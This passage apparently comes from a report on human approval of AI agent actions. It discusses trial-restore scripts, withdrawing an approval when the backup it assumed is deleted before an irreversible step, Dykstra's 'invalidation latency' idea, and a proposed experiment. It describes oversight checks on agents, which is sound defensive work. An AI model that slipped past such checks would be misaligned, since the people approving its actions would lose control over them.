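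A script that runs a trial restore would reliably show whether the engineer's backup works. It takes a day or so to write and some computing time to run, and after that it doesn't depend on her attention. But somebody first has to realise that the migration depends on the backup, and the script won't detect that the agent left out closed accounts. External checks work best for assumptions that people already know about, so methods for finding assumptions are still useful even though the evidence for them is weaker.

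### Withdrawing an approval when an assumption changes

None of these experiments tested ways to handle an assumption that becomes false after approval, for example because a clean-up job deletes the engineer's backup. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes that systems record the assumptions behind security decisions and track when those assumptions stop being valid. He would measure this by "invalidation latency", roughly the time between an assumption failing and the withdrawal of whatever depended on it.

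The engineer's approval could depend on a particular backup file existing and having passed a trial restore. The system would check this condition again immediately before the first irreversible step and cancel the approval if the file was gone. This adds an automatic response to RAND's signpost. The code-hosting site GitHub already offers a simpler check that cancels an approval if someone changes the code afterwards, but it wouldn't react to the deletion of a backup, because the code would be the same.

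Dykstra offers the idea as a design principle and reports no trial. Like a checklist, it would miss any assumption that nobody wrote down. Conditions can also be too sensitive. If an approval lapsed whenever any file changed, the engineer would soon be approving the same plan several times a day and would probably read it less carefully each time.

A trial could measure both effects. Researchers would give engineers a series of sound plans and let them approve each one. Before the agent acted, the researchers would make a recorded assumption false in one plan and an unrecorded assumption false in another. They would count the harmful actions that went ahead and the approvals that lapsed even though they were still sound, and check whether the engineers still read the plans when asked to approve them again.
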